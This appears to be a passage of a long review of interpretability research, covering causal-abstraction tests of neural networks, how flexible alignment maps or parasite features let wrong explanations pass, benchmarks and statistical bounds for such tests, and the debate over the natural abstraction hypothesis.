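$$P[X^H_S \mid \text{do}(X^L_T = x)] = P[X^H_S \mid \text{do}(X^H_T = f_T(x))]$$

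for every low-level state x. This is the usual requirement in mathematics and programming. If someone writes a procedure to sort a list, it has to work for every list.

Fluids don't meet this requirement. The Navier-Stokes equations keep only averages for each small cell. If someone pushed all the molecules in a cell into one corner, their number would stay the same, but the gas would burst out of the corner in a way the equations don't predict. Wentworth therefore replaces the chosen state x with a random one that has the same summary. Under this weaker condition, the equations only have to be right for typical arrangements of the molecules. Crowded corners are still possible, but very unlikely. Even in a cell with only 100 molecules, each equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance that all of them are in one particular eighth of the cell is 1 in $8^{100}$, or about 1 in $2 \times 10^{90}$.

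Wentworth also allows the random state to come from another distribution, such as one representing the machine that carries out the intervention. This matters because a machine might produce arrangements that rarely occur on their own. The weaker condition gives no guarantee against a machine designed to push molecules into corners.

Swapping whole units has a similar limit, because U only receives activations that the network produced on some input. The test is enough to support a claim about what the network does on those inputs, but it gives little evidence about activations that only an unusual input would produce, and people attacking AI systems look for unusual inputs.

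### What it takes to implement a computation

A researcher who says that a network adds a and b first is claiming that it implements a particular computation. Philosophers have found it difficult to say what such claims mean. An early answer was that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's successive states to the computation's successive steps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this definition made implementation trivial, because with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any physical system would implement almost any computation.

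In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require the mapping from a system to a computation to preserve the effects of interventions. The mapping can have two stages. The first, a translation, redescribes the system in new variables without losing information, as a rotation does. The second, a constructive abstraction, groups the new variables and discards detail. A system implements a computation only if such a mapping exists. They call this the "No Computation without Abstraction" principle and present it as a necessary condition that may not be sufficient.

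They illustrate the difficulty with two circuits that compare two pairs of objects. The first circuit works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and then whether those two answers are the same. The second circuit also works out whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. It calculates the final answer directly from all four objects and copies it to the output. No part of it seems to represent whether the second pair matches.

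But someone can translate the second circuit into the first. The second pair matches exactly when the unused result and the final answer agree:

| First pair matches? | Final answer | Do these two agree? | Second pair matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

So the second circuit meets the condition for implementing the first circuit's algorithm, but the interventions it requires are odd. To set "the first pair matches" to yes, an engineer would have to fix the unused result at yes and rewire the final answer to depend only on the second pair. Many people would deny that the second circuit works by comparing pairs. If there is no limit on the translation, even a wrong account of a network can meet the condition.

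Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. When the aim is to explain only one fixed behaviour, they are inclined to treat the condition as sufficient, because even an odd translation tells an engineer how to control the system. But people usually want to know what a system will do next. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she judges each pair separately, she should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A child who had learned the answers for shapes and faces in some other way might fail.

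Prediction therefore gives researchers a reason to prefer some translations to others. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simple translations, such as rotations, are more likely to pick out variables that the network uses when it processes a new input. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which located variables with simple translations and found that they helped to predict how language models handled variants of a task, such as the question about price limits in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Simple translations don't always work, because some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a way that no rotation can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

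They also use interventions to explain what it means for part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition, while the swap in the three-digit network also tests the other two. With the digits 2 and 3 as input, U receives an activation that stands for 6, and the network uses this false sum to produce 10 instead of 9.

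## How a wrong abstraction can pass the tests

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard causal and statistical methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. The chip should have been an easy subject because they could observe every part of it, and its engineers had built it from modules, so people already knew what a correct high-level description looked like. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) write in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that Jonas and Kording still failed to recover any meaningful high-level properties of the chip. Méloux and colleagues use the study to illustrate how hard it is to find the right high-level variables when nobody agrees on how to measure success.

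Suppose a transistor on a chip helps carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next, and a game does sums that need a carry but a clock program doesn't. An investigator who removes the transistor will find that the game stops working while the clock program still runs, and she might conclude that the transistor is for the game. Her result is real and repeatable, but "game transistor" is the wrong variable, and removing more transistors one at a time would only give her more labels of the same kind.

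The swaps in the previous section are a stricter test, because a researcher has to state a whole algorithm and predict the output of each swap. But she also has to choose an alignment map, and with a flexible enough map a wrong algorithm can pass.

### When the map does the work

Suppose a three-digit network has memorised all 1,000 answers. One of its layers has two units. The first holds a code for the input, such as 234 for the digits 2, 3 and 4, and the second is always 0. The rest of the network ignores the second unit and looks up the code in a list of answers, so no part of the network adds a and b.

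A researcher who believes that the network calculates s = a + b can still find a map that seems to prove her right. Her map turns the two activations into s and r, where r records the first and last digits. For the base (2,3,4), s is 5 and r is 24. She replaces s with 6, taken from the source (5,1,9), and converts back. The first digit is 2, the last is 4, and the first two must now add up to 6, so the digits are 2, 4 and 4, and the map sets the first unit to 244. The network looks up 244 and outputs 10, as she predicted.

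About a third of random swaps produce a combination that no input has. For example, if the source begins with two nines, s is 18, and the middle digit would have to be 16. The map can send this combination to any activations that give the right answer. It could set the first unit to 994 and the second to some nonzero number, so that no two combinations share activations. The network then outputs 22, which is 18 + 4.

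With this map, all one million swaps succeed. A colleague who thinks the network adds b and c first can build another map in the same way and also score 100%. Both explanations of the network are wrong, because the addition takes place in the maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

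1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information in the input.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units and layers to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

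These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

However, the proof shows only that a map exists. Building it may require complete knowledge of the network, and a computer might never learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps, using a reversible neural network as the flexible map.

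One experiment used the previous section's task of comparing two pairs of objects. When the map was a rotation, the scores of two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, and a researcher might have taken this as a clue to where the network does its comparisons. The drop disappeared when the flexible map was used.

In another example, language models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm first checks whether the two names repeat in the same order, then uses the result to choose a name.

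| Network | Algorithm | Swaps predicted correctly with the flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | Compare both pairs | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| Small network, random weights | Compare both pairs | Over 80% |
| Small network, trained | Copy the first object, then answer | About 50% |
| Language models, random weights | Check the order of the names | 100% |

A language model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the perfect score can't be evidence that it uses the algorithm. The proof's fifth condition requires a network that solves the task, so the evidence that incapable networks can be matched to the algorithm is purely experimental. The match is probably possible because random weights still preserve the words of the sentence in some scrambled form, and the map learns the rest of the computation.

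The third row is an exception. An algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network retained the object's identity but that the flexible map was too small to extract it. So the theorem's claim about "any algorithm" does not yet hold for the maps that people can train.

### Linear maps can fail too

A linear map can't use the lookup trick, because splitting 234 into its digits is not a linear operation. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong algorithm can pass even when the map is linear.

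Their example is subject-verb agreement. A competent language model writes "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter". The subject's gender doesn't affect the verb, so "The man" and "The woman" both take "is". A nonsensical rule would be that men take "is" and women take "are".

Suppose a model writes "is" when an activation n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Someone adds a unit g, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but connects it to nothing later in the model, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original on every input. Suppose also that all the test sentences have singular subjects, with n equal to −1 throughout.

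A researcher can then choose the coordinates

$$u = n + 2g, \qquad v = g$$

This map is linear and reversible, since n = u − 2v. A sentence about a man has u = −3 and v = −1, while a sentence about a woman has u = 1 and v = 1. If the researcher takes u from the woman's sentence and puts it into the man's, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the model writes "are". If the researcher puts the man's u into the woman's sentence, n becomes −3 − 2 = −5 and the model writes "is". Both outputs match the nonsensical rule.

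The map connects g with n, which the model never does. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins two directions (weighted combinations of activations), one that separates the inputs into classes, here men and women, and one that steers the output, here towards a singular or plural verb.

They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the steering direction reliably controls the output and the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each class. Rotations need stricter conditions because they can't stretch anything. In the example, rotating by 45 degrees would only move n from −1 to 0 after the swap. But if g were −3 for men and 3 for women, the same rotation would move n to 2, and the model would write "are".

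Ordinary sentences show that this rule is wrong, since the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A wrong rule can also pass the test in a real model, without an artificial unit. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, which handles both gender and number correctly. They rotated all the activations, applied a reversible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swapped one of those two. On sentences not used in the search, the swaps strongly shifted the model towards the verb predicted by the nonsensical rule. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

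The second task was two-digit addition, where the false account is much easier to believe. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, gets over 99% of such sums right. A researcher might suppose the model has a variable for the carry. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

An earlier benchmark had found no rotation that could do this. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, but Sutter and colleagues found evidence that it had not located the model's carry. They moved activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answers rose or fell by 10 along the other diagonal. When they repeated this with a real feature, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural,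 the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

They also deleted the two dimensions altogether, and the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model had relied on those dimensions to carry digits, it should have got many more sums wrong. Deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%.

This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part, and Llama may have a carry variable in some other form. Rotations also did badly in the previous section's search for the carried digit in four-digit sums. The natural next step is to try a more flexible map, but a high score from one would not settle the question.

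Researchers had argued about a similar problem before. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described swaps that exploit a direction the rest of the network ignores, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can overlap with such directions, so using one doesn't prove a mistake. In *Parasite Features*, the fault is instead that the two directions are unrelated in the model's own calculation, although the model may well use the separating direction for some other purpose.

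The weak point of the argument is the word "unrelated", which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. In the grammar task, gender clearly shouldn't affect the verb. But when two numbers are added, the last digits do affect the tens digit of the sum, so the argument there depends on the geometry and the deletion test.

### Ten systems with known explanations

When researchers test an explanation of a real neural network, they usually don't know the right answer. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by building a benchmark of ten simulated systems with explanations that experts agree on. The systems include a gas, predators and prey, heat flow, a gene network, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote out the low-level model, the high-level model and the abstraction map, then deliberately broke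 some part of the explanation.

One study tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Some compare outputs on ordinary inputs, some compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input, and others measure how much information the internal states contain. None of these three kinds reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and several information-based measures even gave bad scores to correct explanations. The only measures that worked consistently were some of those based on interventions.

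Six controlled experiments contained subtler faults, each invisible in ordinary behaviour or detectable only with particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six. It checks only the final output, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate variable. Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected four when they tested only the parts the explanation mentioned, and all six when they also disturbed the parts it left out.

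The Causal Abstraction Error is the average distance $D$, over many interventions $i$, between the results of the previous section's two routes, one through the low-level model and one through the high-level model:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[D\big(\tau(L_i),\, H_{\omega(i)}\big)\right]$$

In one version, a computer calculates it as follows:

1. It picks some high-level variables at random and chooses values for them.
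2. It picks a random low-level state that the abstraction map turns into those values.
3. In some of the tests, it also overwrites the parts that the explanation leaves out with random values.
4. It runs both models, translates the low-level result, and measures the distance between them.

Step 3 tests faithfulness, which means that the parts an abstraction leaves out do not affect the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose a three-digit network has a unit U that holds a + b, and another unit W that is 0 for every ordinary input. The network outputs U + c + W. A researcher who ignores W will predict all one million swaps correctly, because W is 0 in all of them. But W could become 5 when the input contains some unusual symbol, and then every sum would be wrong by 5. Step 3 would reveal that the output depends on W, because adding −1, 0 or 1 to W at random makes the output wrong by 1 in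 two thirds of the tests.

The same step can cause false alarms, because random values may put a network into states that no input would produce. In one of the six experiments, disturbing the omitted parts made the correct explanation look worse and the broken one harder to detect. A researcher who finds a large effect from W still has to check whether any input could produce it.

For most of the systems, around 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken explanation from a valid one, but rare faults can take many more to detect. If an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, like the hypothesis about a network that mishandles two nines, 30 random tests will miss the fault 74% of the time. It takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Méloux and colleagues similarly found that the number of tests needed for their compiled transformers depended on how rare the fault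 was, not on the size of the network.

They also acknowledge a serious limit of their measure. It scores an explanation together with its abstraction map, so someone could still get a good score by designing an elaborate map. They require each high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level parts, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

They also designed the measure, chose the systems and created the faults, so the measure's perfect record in the six experiments is less impressive than it would be on someone else's benchmark. They suggest blind evaluations for future versions. The only transformers in the benchmark came from a compiler, so the results are indirect evidence about language models that learned from data. Tiago Pimentel is an author of this paper and of both papers by Sutter and colleagues, which is another reason to want independent replications.

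### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to use simpler maps. In the 2025 study, Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter language model through training. The model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 steps. The flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start, but a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, as one would expect if the test measured something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read this as support for linear maps but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

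Simple maps can also miss information. There is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear forms, which a researcher who allows only rotations will not find. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow to get a better score. Researchers debated the same question about probes years earlier and never settled it. A useful precaution is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it scores just as well there, the original score is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

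Testing on new inputs helps when they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on test sentences that the search had not used, so an ordinary split between training and test data did not expose the problem. The score was low when they trained on one set of names and tested on another. The map had learned about particular names, whereas a real check on the order of names should work for any of them. But the parasite features also worked on held-out data, and a map that exploits a stable pattern in the activations may pass even a demanding version of this test.

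Intervening on the parts an explanation omits would reveal the ignored unit W, but not the fault in the maps for the memorising network, because those maps cover everything the network uses. In the deletion test in *Parasite Features*, a researcher instead removes the parts that are essential according to the explanation and expects the behaviour to break. Both tests are harder to interpret in networks that can compensate for damage.

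Statistical guarantees address a different weakness. Researchers often run some interventions, look at the score, and decide whether to continue, which makes it easy to stop at a lucky moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

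$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, this means 738 tests for a margin of five percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of one point. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the results, and a version that narrows faster when the scores vary little. In one case, that version needed 64 tests to establish a score of at least 90%, while a simpler one needed 1,141.

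Asiaee's results also show how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. He tested smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The swaps replaced each unit's activation with a fixed probability:

| How the smaller network was made | Agreement when 10% of units are swapped | Agreement when 50% are swapped |
|---|---|---|
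| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

On its own, the 98.4% could give too favorable an impression of how well merging preserved the network's workings. Keeping units at random scored 95.4% in the same test, and none of the three came close to 90% with more severe swaps.

More tests and narrower intervals can't fix a bad map. Asiaee claims only that his method estimates a quantity reliably, not that the quantity captures the causal structure of interest. For example, a researcher could use the method to certify with high confidence that a random language model scores nearly 100% on the name task.

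Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that matching an algorithm is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the network implements it. They compare networks with each other instead. They built 600 networks from six known algorithms for a task that can be solved by sorting or counting numbers, and all were at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means two groups are indistinguishable by their internal activations, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Such comparisons could let researchers study a small network in place of a large one. Researchers would still need a correct explanation of the small network, and they must already know which parts of each network they can alter without changing its algorithm to make the comparison.

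### A checklist for published claims

Suppose a paper claims that part of a network computes some variable, and reports a high score for swaps as evidence. Each gap in that evidence is a reason to trust the score less, though the claim may still be true.

1. **Which variable, where, and for which inputs?** "Layer 20 holds the carry in two-digit sums" is a testable claim. "The model understands carrying" is not.
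2. **How flexible was the alignment map?** A high score from a non-linear map means little without further evidence. A linear map is better but not sufficient.
3. **What do the controls score?** Look for the same procedure applied to a network with random weights, to randomly chosen units, and to an algorithm that is obviously wrong.
4. **How different were the test inputs?** Other sentences with the same names are a weaker test than sentences with new names.
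5. **What happened when the researchers disturbed the parts they left out?** If they never tried, they have assumed faithfulness and not tested it.
6. **What happened when they removed the part they describe?** If the network does the task almost as well without it, it may be a parasite feature, or the network may have a backup.
7. **Do the swaps produce activations that occur naturally?** If not, the result may not apply to anything the network does on real inputs.
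8. **How many interventions did they run, of what kind, and when did they decide to stop?** To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction p of interventions, they need roughly 3/p of them.
9. **Who designed the test?** A method that wins on its inventors' own benchmark needs a trial on somebody else's.

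## Checking whether another mind would use the same abstraction

Researchers who look inside a network for a carried digit start with a variable people already use, and the network may have nothing like it. Suppose a hospital trains an AI system to predict which patients will return within a month, and the system sorts them by billing codes and the timing of their blood tests. If it represents two patients identically and only one of them is in pain, no alignment map, however flexible, can recover "in pain" from its activations. People also couldn't use the system's own variables to give it the goal of relieving pain.

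Erik and colleagues describe an especially fortunate alternative, in which most AI systems learn human values as a distinct concept. Alignment would then mostly mean pointing a system at something it already represents, and even crude methods might work. If systems learned ordinary human concepts but not human values, their internals would still be easier for researchers to read. If they learned neither, researchers might do better to focus on training systems to use human concepts.

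*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) relies on some agreement of this kind. It proposes to understand abstraction well enough to interpret networks reliably, search an AI system's internal concepts for a good target, and redirect the system's planning towards it. The last two steps require the system to have a suitable concept.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts: the world allows small summaries, such as the temperature of a gas; people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind; and many other kinds of mind come to use the same ones. Someone could accept the first two parts and reject the third, for example by thinking that the world contains many good summaries and that people use only the ones that suit human brains.

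Erik and colleagues also require the shared summaries to be roughly discrete. One mind might track a gear's rotation speed and temperature, while another tracks only three times the speed plus twice the temperature. If every mixture of the two were equally useful, different minds could use the same small body of information without sharing any concepts. Under the hypothesis, therefore, nearly all minds treat speed and temperature as separate quantities. Two minds still need not have the same concepts at any given moment. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but needs only a few examples to acquire one.

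The main argument that different minds would use the same abstraction is that most details never affect anything far away, so different minds have to predict similar things. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, and the same would be true of almost anything else that has to deal with the cat.

Language also provides some evidence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. A rough calculation supports this. There are $2^{100}$ black-and-white pictures of 100 pixels, and a category could include or exclude each one. A child who thought every category equally likely would learn nothing about one picture from the labels on others, so she would need about $10^{30}$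 labels to learn the category. If she already had a list of 1,000 candidate categories, ten labels could be enough, provided each one halved the list.

This is good evidence that different people have the same candidates. But people also have the same type of brain, and Erik and colleagues consider similarities between human minds only weak evidence about minds in general.

### The two natural latent conditions

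To test the hypothesis, researchers need to say which summaries count as natural. Wentworth and Lorell do this with latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of a system. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The first, mediation, requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

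$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

The second, redundancy, requires each part to determine the latent almost completely:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about the latent, in bits, that remains once $X_1$ is known, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Mediation requires the latent to include everything the parts share, while redundancy excludes anything that only one of them contains. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions for two well-separated regions, because a thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other.

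A biased coin shows how the conditions can hold or fail. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone who doesn't know this flips it 500 times, then another 500. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. Each batch also gives an estimate of the bias with a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

so either batch alone is enough to show that the bias is close to 0.6. With two single flips, mediation still holds but redundancy fails badly, because one result of heads is compatible with almost any bias. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, concludes that no other latent does well for two flips either.

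The redundancy condition is easier to measure if the coin can be only one of two types, heads-heavy with a bias of 0.6 or tails-heavy with a bias of 0.4, and both are equally likely. The latent is then the type, which is worth one bit:

| Flips in each batch | Chance of guessing the type wrongly from one batch | Bits of uncertainty left about the type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.97 |
| 25 | 15% | 0.51 |
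| 100 | 2% | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.0003% | 0.00001 |

Whether a latent is natural therefore depends on how the observations are divided. A thousand coin flips taken one at a time have no good natural latent under the strict condition, but the same flips split into two batches of 500 do. Similarly, one dog isn't enough to work out the general properties of dogs, because it may have three legs, but two large random groups of dogs would give nearly the same answer.

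### When one concept is a function of another

Suppose a person explains the coin flips with one latent and an AI system explains them with another. Wentworth and Lorell asked when the person can be sure that her latent is a function of the system's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of the system's latent could work out hers. They assume that

- the person and the system give the same probabilities to everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ might turn out to be,
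- they agree on how to divide the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and
- each one's latent makes the two parts independent.

Under these assumptions, the person has the guarantee for every latent the system might use if and only if her own latent is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose the person can work out her latent from either part, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given the system's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda$, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. The person's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of the system's latent.

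For the other direction, the system could use all of $X_1$ as its latent. This makes the parts independent, because someone who knows $X_1$ can't learn anything about it from $X_2$. If the person's latent is a function of whatever the system uses, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and, by the same argument, of $X_2$ alone, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

In the coin example, the system might store the complete record of the first 500 flips. The person can still recover her concept, the type of coin, by counting the heads. If each batch is a single flip and the system stores only the first result, she will get the type wrong 40% of the time.

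The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. If the latents make the parts exactly independent, the system's latent leaves at most $2\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the person's. This limit is about 0.00003 bits for batches of 500 flips and about 0.17 bits for batches of 100. For batches of 25 it is just over one bit, which guarantees nothing because the type contains only one bit. Wentworth and Lorell consider a related case where the bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and the latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000. A second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this latent, so the coin's bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

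The guarantee generally holds in only one direction. For example, the system's latent could be the type of coin together with the date it was minted, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person has any concept of the date. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. But an AI system may have important concepts that aren't natural latents over anything people observe, and nobody can use this theorem to find them.

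### What the theorem takes for granted

The assumption that both sides already make the same predictions is a strong one. People build AI systems partly to predict things they can't predict themselves, and the hospital's system may never have received a report of pain. If a concept doesn't affect anything the system has to predict, the system doesn't need to represent it.

Part of the guarantee can still hold when two minds make different predictions. Suppose the system notices that the person flipping the coin always copies the last result of the first batch into the start of the second. Its predictions now differ from those of someone who hasn't noticed, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. But either batch still reveals the type of the coin, and the system's latent still has to account for everything the batches share. The first half of the proof relies only on these two conditions,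 so the type remains a function of the system's latent. It would be a more serious problem for the concept if the system discovered that someone had swapped the coins between batches, because "the type of the coin" would no longer have a single value.

The theorem also concerns only what information the system stores, not how hard it is to extract, so it would hold even if the system encrypted its record of the first batch.

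Another difficulty is that no finite batch of flips completely determines a concept like the exact bias of a coin, which could be any number between 0 and 1. Doubling the data adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. For example, going from 500 flips to 1,000 reduces the typical error from 0.022 to 0.015. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from one batch, but if the rounding is too coarse, the batches still share information that the rounded number omits.

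Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser version of redundancy, in which the parts must give nearly the same information about the latent but need not determine it. This version gave weaker guarantees. They then thought they had proved that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists approximately, one of the stricter kind does too. According to an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had "a fatal flaw" and the problem is still open. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, but it may cover fewer real concepts than they had hoped.

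### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely converge in practice. They cite the many human-interpretable concepts that researchers have found in neural networks, the success of methods that merge or graft networks together, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which suggests that modern networks come to represent things in similar ways. They call the evidence "ample" and describe convergence as the default, at least to a large extent.

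That seems too strong. People usually merge language models that developers fine-tuned from the same original. These models shared most of their weights before they learned anything different, so merging them successfully is weak evidence that separately trained networks would agree. Searches for human concepts are also one-sided, because a researcher who looks for 50 human concepts in a network and finds 45 still doesn't know how many of the network's other variables have no human counterpart.

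In 2023, Erik and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same abstractions. Image networks often developed similar circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of very different sizes contained components that continue a repeated pattern in much the same way. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appeared in one network and not in others. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen found that copies of BERT from different training runs generalised differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that small networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order.

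Networks can also give the same answers while working very differently inside, as Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks did. But Sun and Toneva built those networks from algorithms they had chosen, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such differences.

Researchers also have to decide how flexible a map to allow when they compare two networks. Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm to a language model with random weights by using a flexible enough map. Equally flexible maps between two networks might produce agreement almost everywhere, so a claim of convergence needs the same controls as a claim about a circuit.

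### Whether shared human data explains the agreement

Even real agreement between networks might come from their training data. Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into categories such as dogs, chairs and debts, and people chose and labelled many of the pictures that image networks learn from. If two networks trained on such data both acquire the concept of a debt, that doesn't show that an alien would acquire it too.

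In the coin example, two single flips have no good natural latent. But suppose a clerk knows which type of coin it is and writes "heads-heavy" or "tails-heavy" next to each result. Each observation is now a flip and a label. Either observation reveals the type, and the flips are independent given the type, so the type meets both conditions exactly. The type is a natural latent of these records only because the clerk added the labels. Any system that had to predict the records would still have good reason to learn it.

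If a language model represents debts roughly as people do, the cause may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to use that fact. But the cause does matter for predicting whether the agreement will last when developers train systems on data that people didn't write, or reward them for results over a long period of further training. If human text produced the agreement, it could weaken as other kinds of training become more important.

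Evidence from AlphaZero is less exposed to this objection because the program learned chess by playing against itself, not from human games. It still developed representations of concepts that human players use. This is a better test of convergence than finding a concept of "dog" in a model trained on the internet, although chess is a narrow domain with exact rules.

Animals also learn without human labels. Erik and colleagues quote an overview by Jan Kirchner reporting that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines or edges at a particular angle. But some mammals arrange these neurons in pinwheel patterns and others don't. The animals also share an evolutionary history, and detecting an edge is much simpler than having a concept of fairness.

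Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks of different designs on recordings of physical systems, with no captions and as little human selection as possible, and checking whether the networks represent the same quantities. Wentworth describes much the same experiment in *The Plan* as one of two main routes to understanding natural abstractions. If networks trained separately on video of moving fluids all represented vortices, human language could not explain the match.

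### Criticisms of the programme

In 2023, Erik and colleagues mainly objected that the theorems did not support the hypothesis. No theorem showed that minds under any sort of selection would converge on the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions were discrete. The mathematics described all the redundant information in a system at once, without separating a gear's speed from its temperature. Erik and colleagues were therefore unconvinced by Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down", and advised readers to judge the hypothesis by examples and experiments.

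They also criticised how Wentworth worked. He had published proof sketches in the hope that a mathematician would tidy them up, but nobody did for about a year and a half, until the critics wrote out two of the proofs themselves. Wentworth answered that adding rigour before finding the right formal framework is a mistake, and that academic incentives push people to make their work defensible at the expense of finding out what is true. He said he had a good deal of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form that outsiders could check.

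This is a reasonable way to run one's own research, but it gives other people little reason to rely on the results. The flawed proof of 2025 also supports the critics, because Wentworth and Lorell had reorganised their paper around a result that seemed settled but wasn't.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. He explained the idea's appeal with the example of a numbered particle in a box of gas. Someone who learns more physics gets better at predicting the particle's velocity after a long time, but only up to a point. After that, anyone who can't simulate every collision exactly, even a superintelligence, can do no better than use the gas's average energy. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be a little like energy in this respect.

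The mathematics disappointed Soares. One of Wentworth's central theorems applied only to an infinite collection of variables, and Soares could not get a useful version for a finite one. He pointed out that the things we form abstractions about, such as windows, are finite in number. Another theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists, which he thought was close to assuming the conclusion. He wanted to know when and why such summaries exist.

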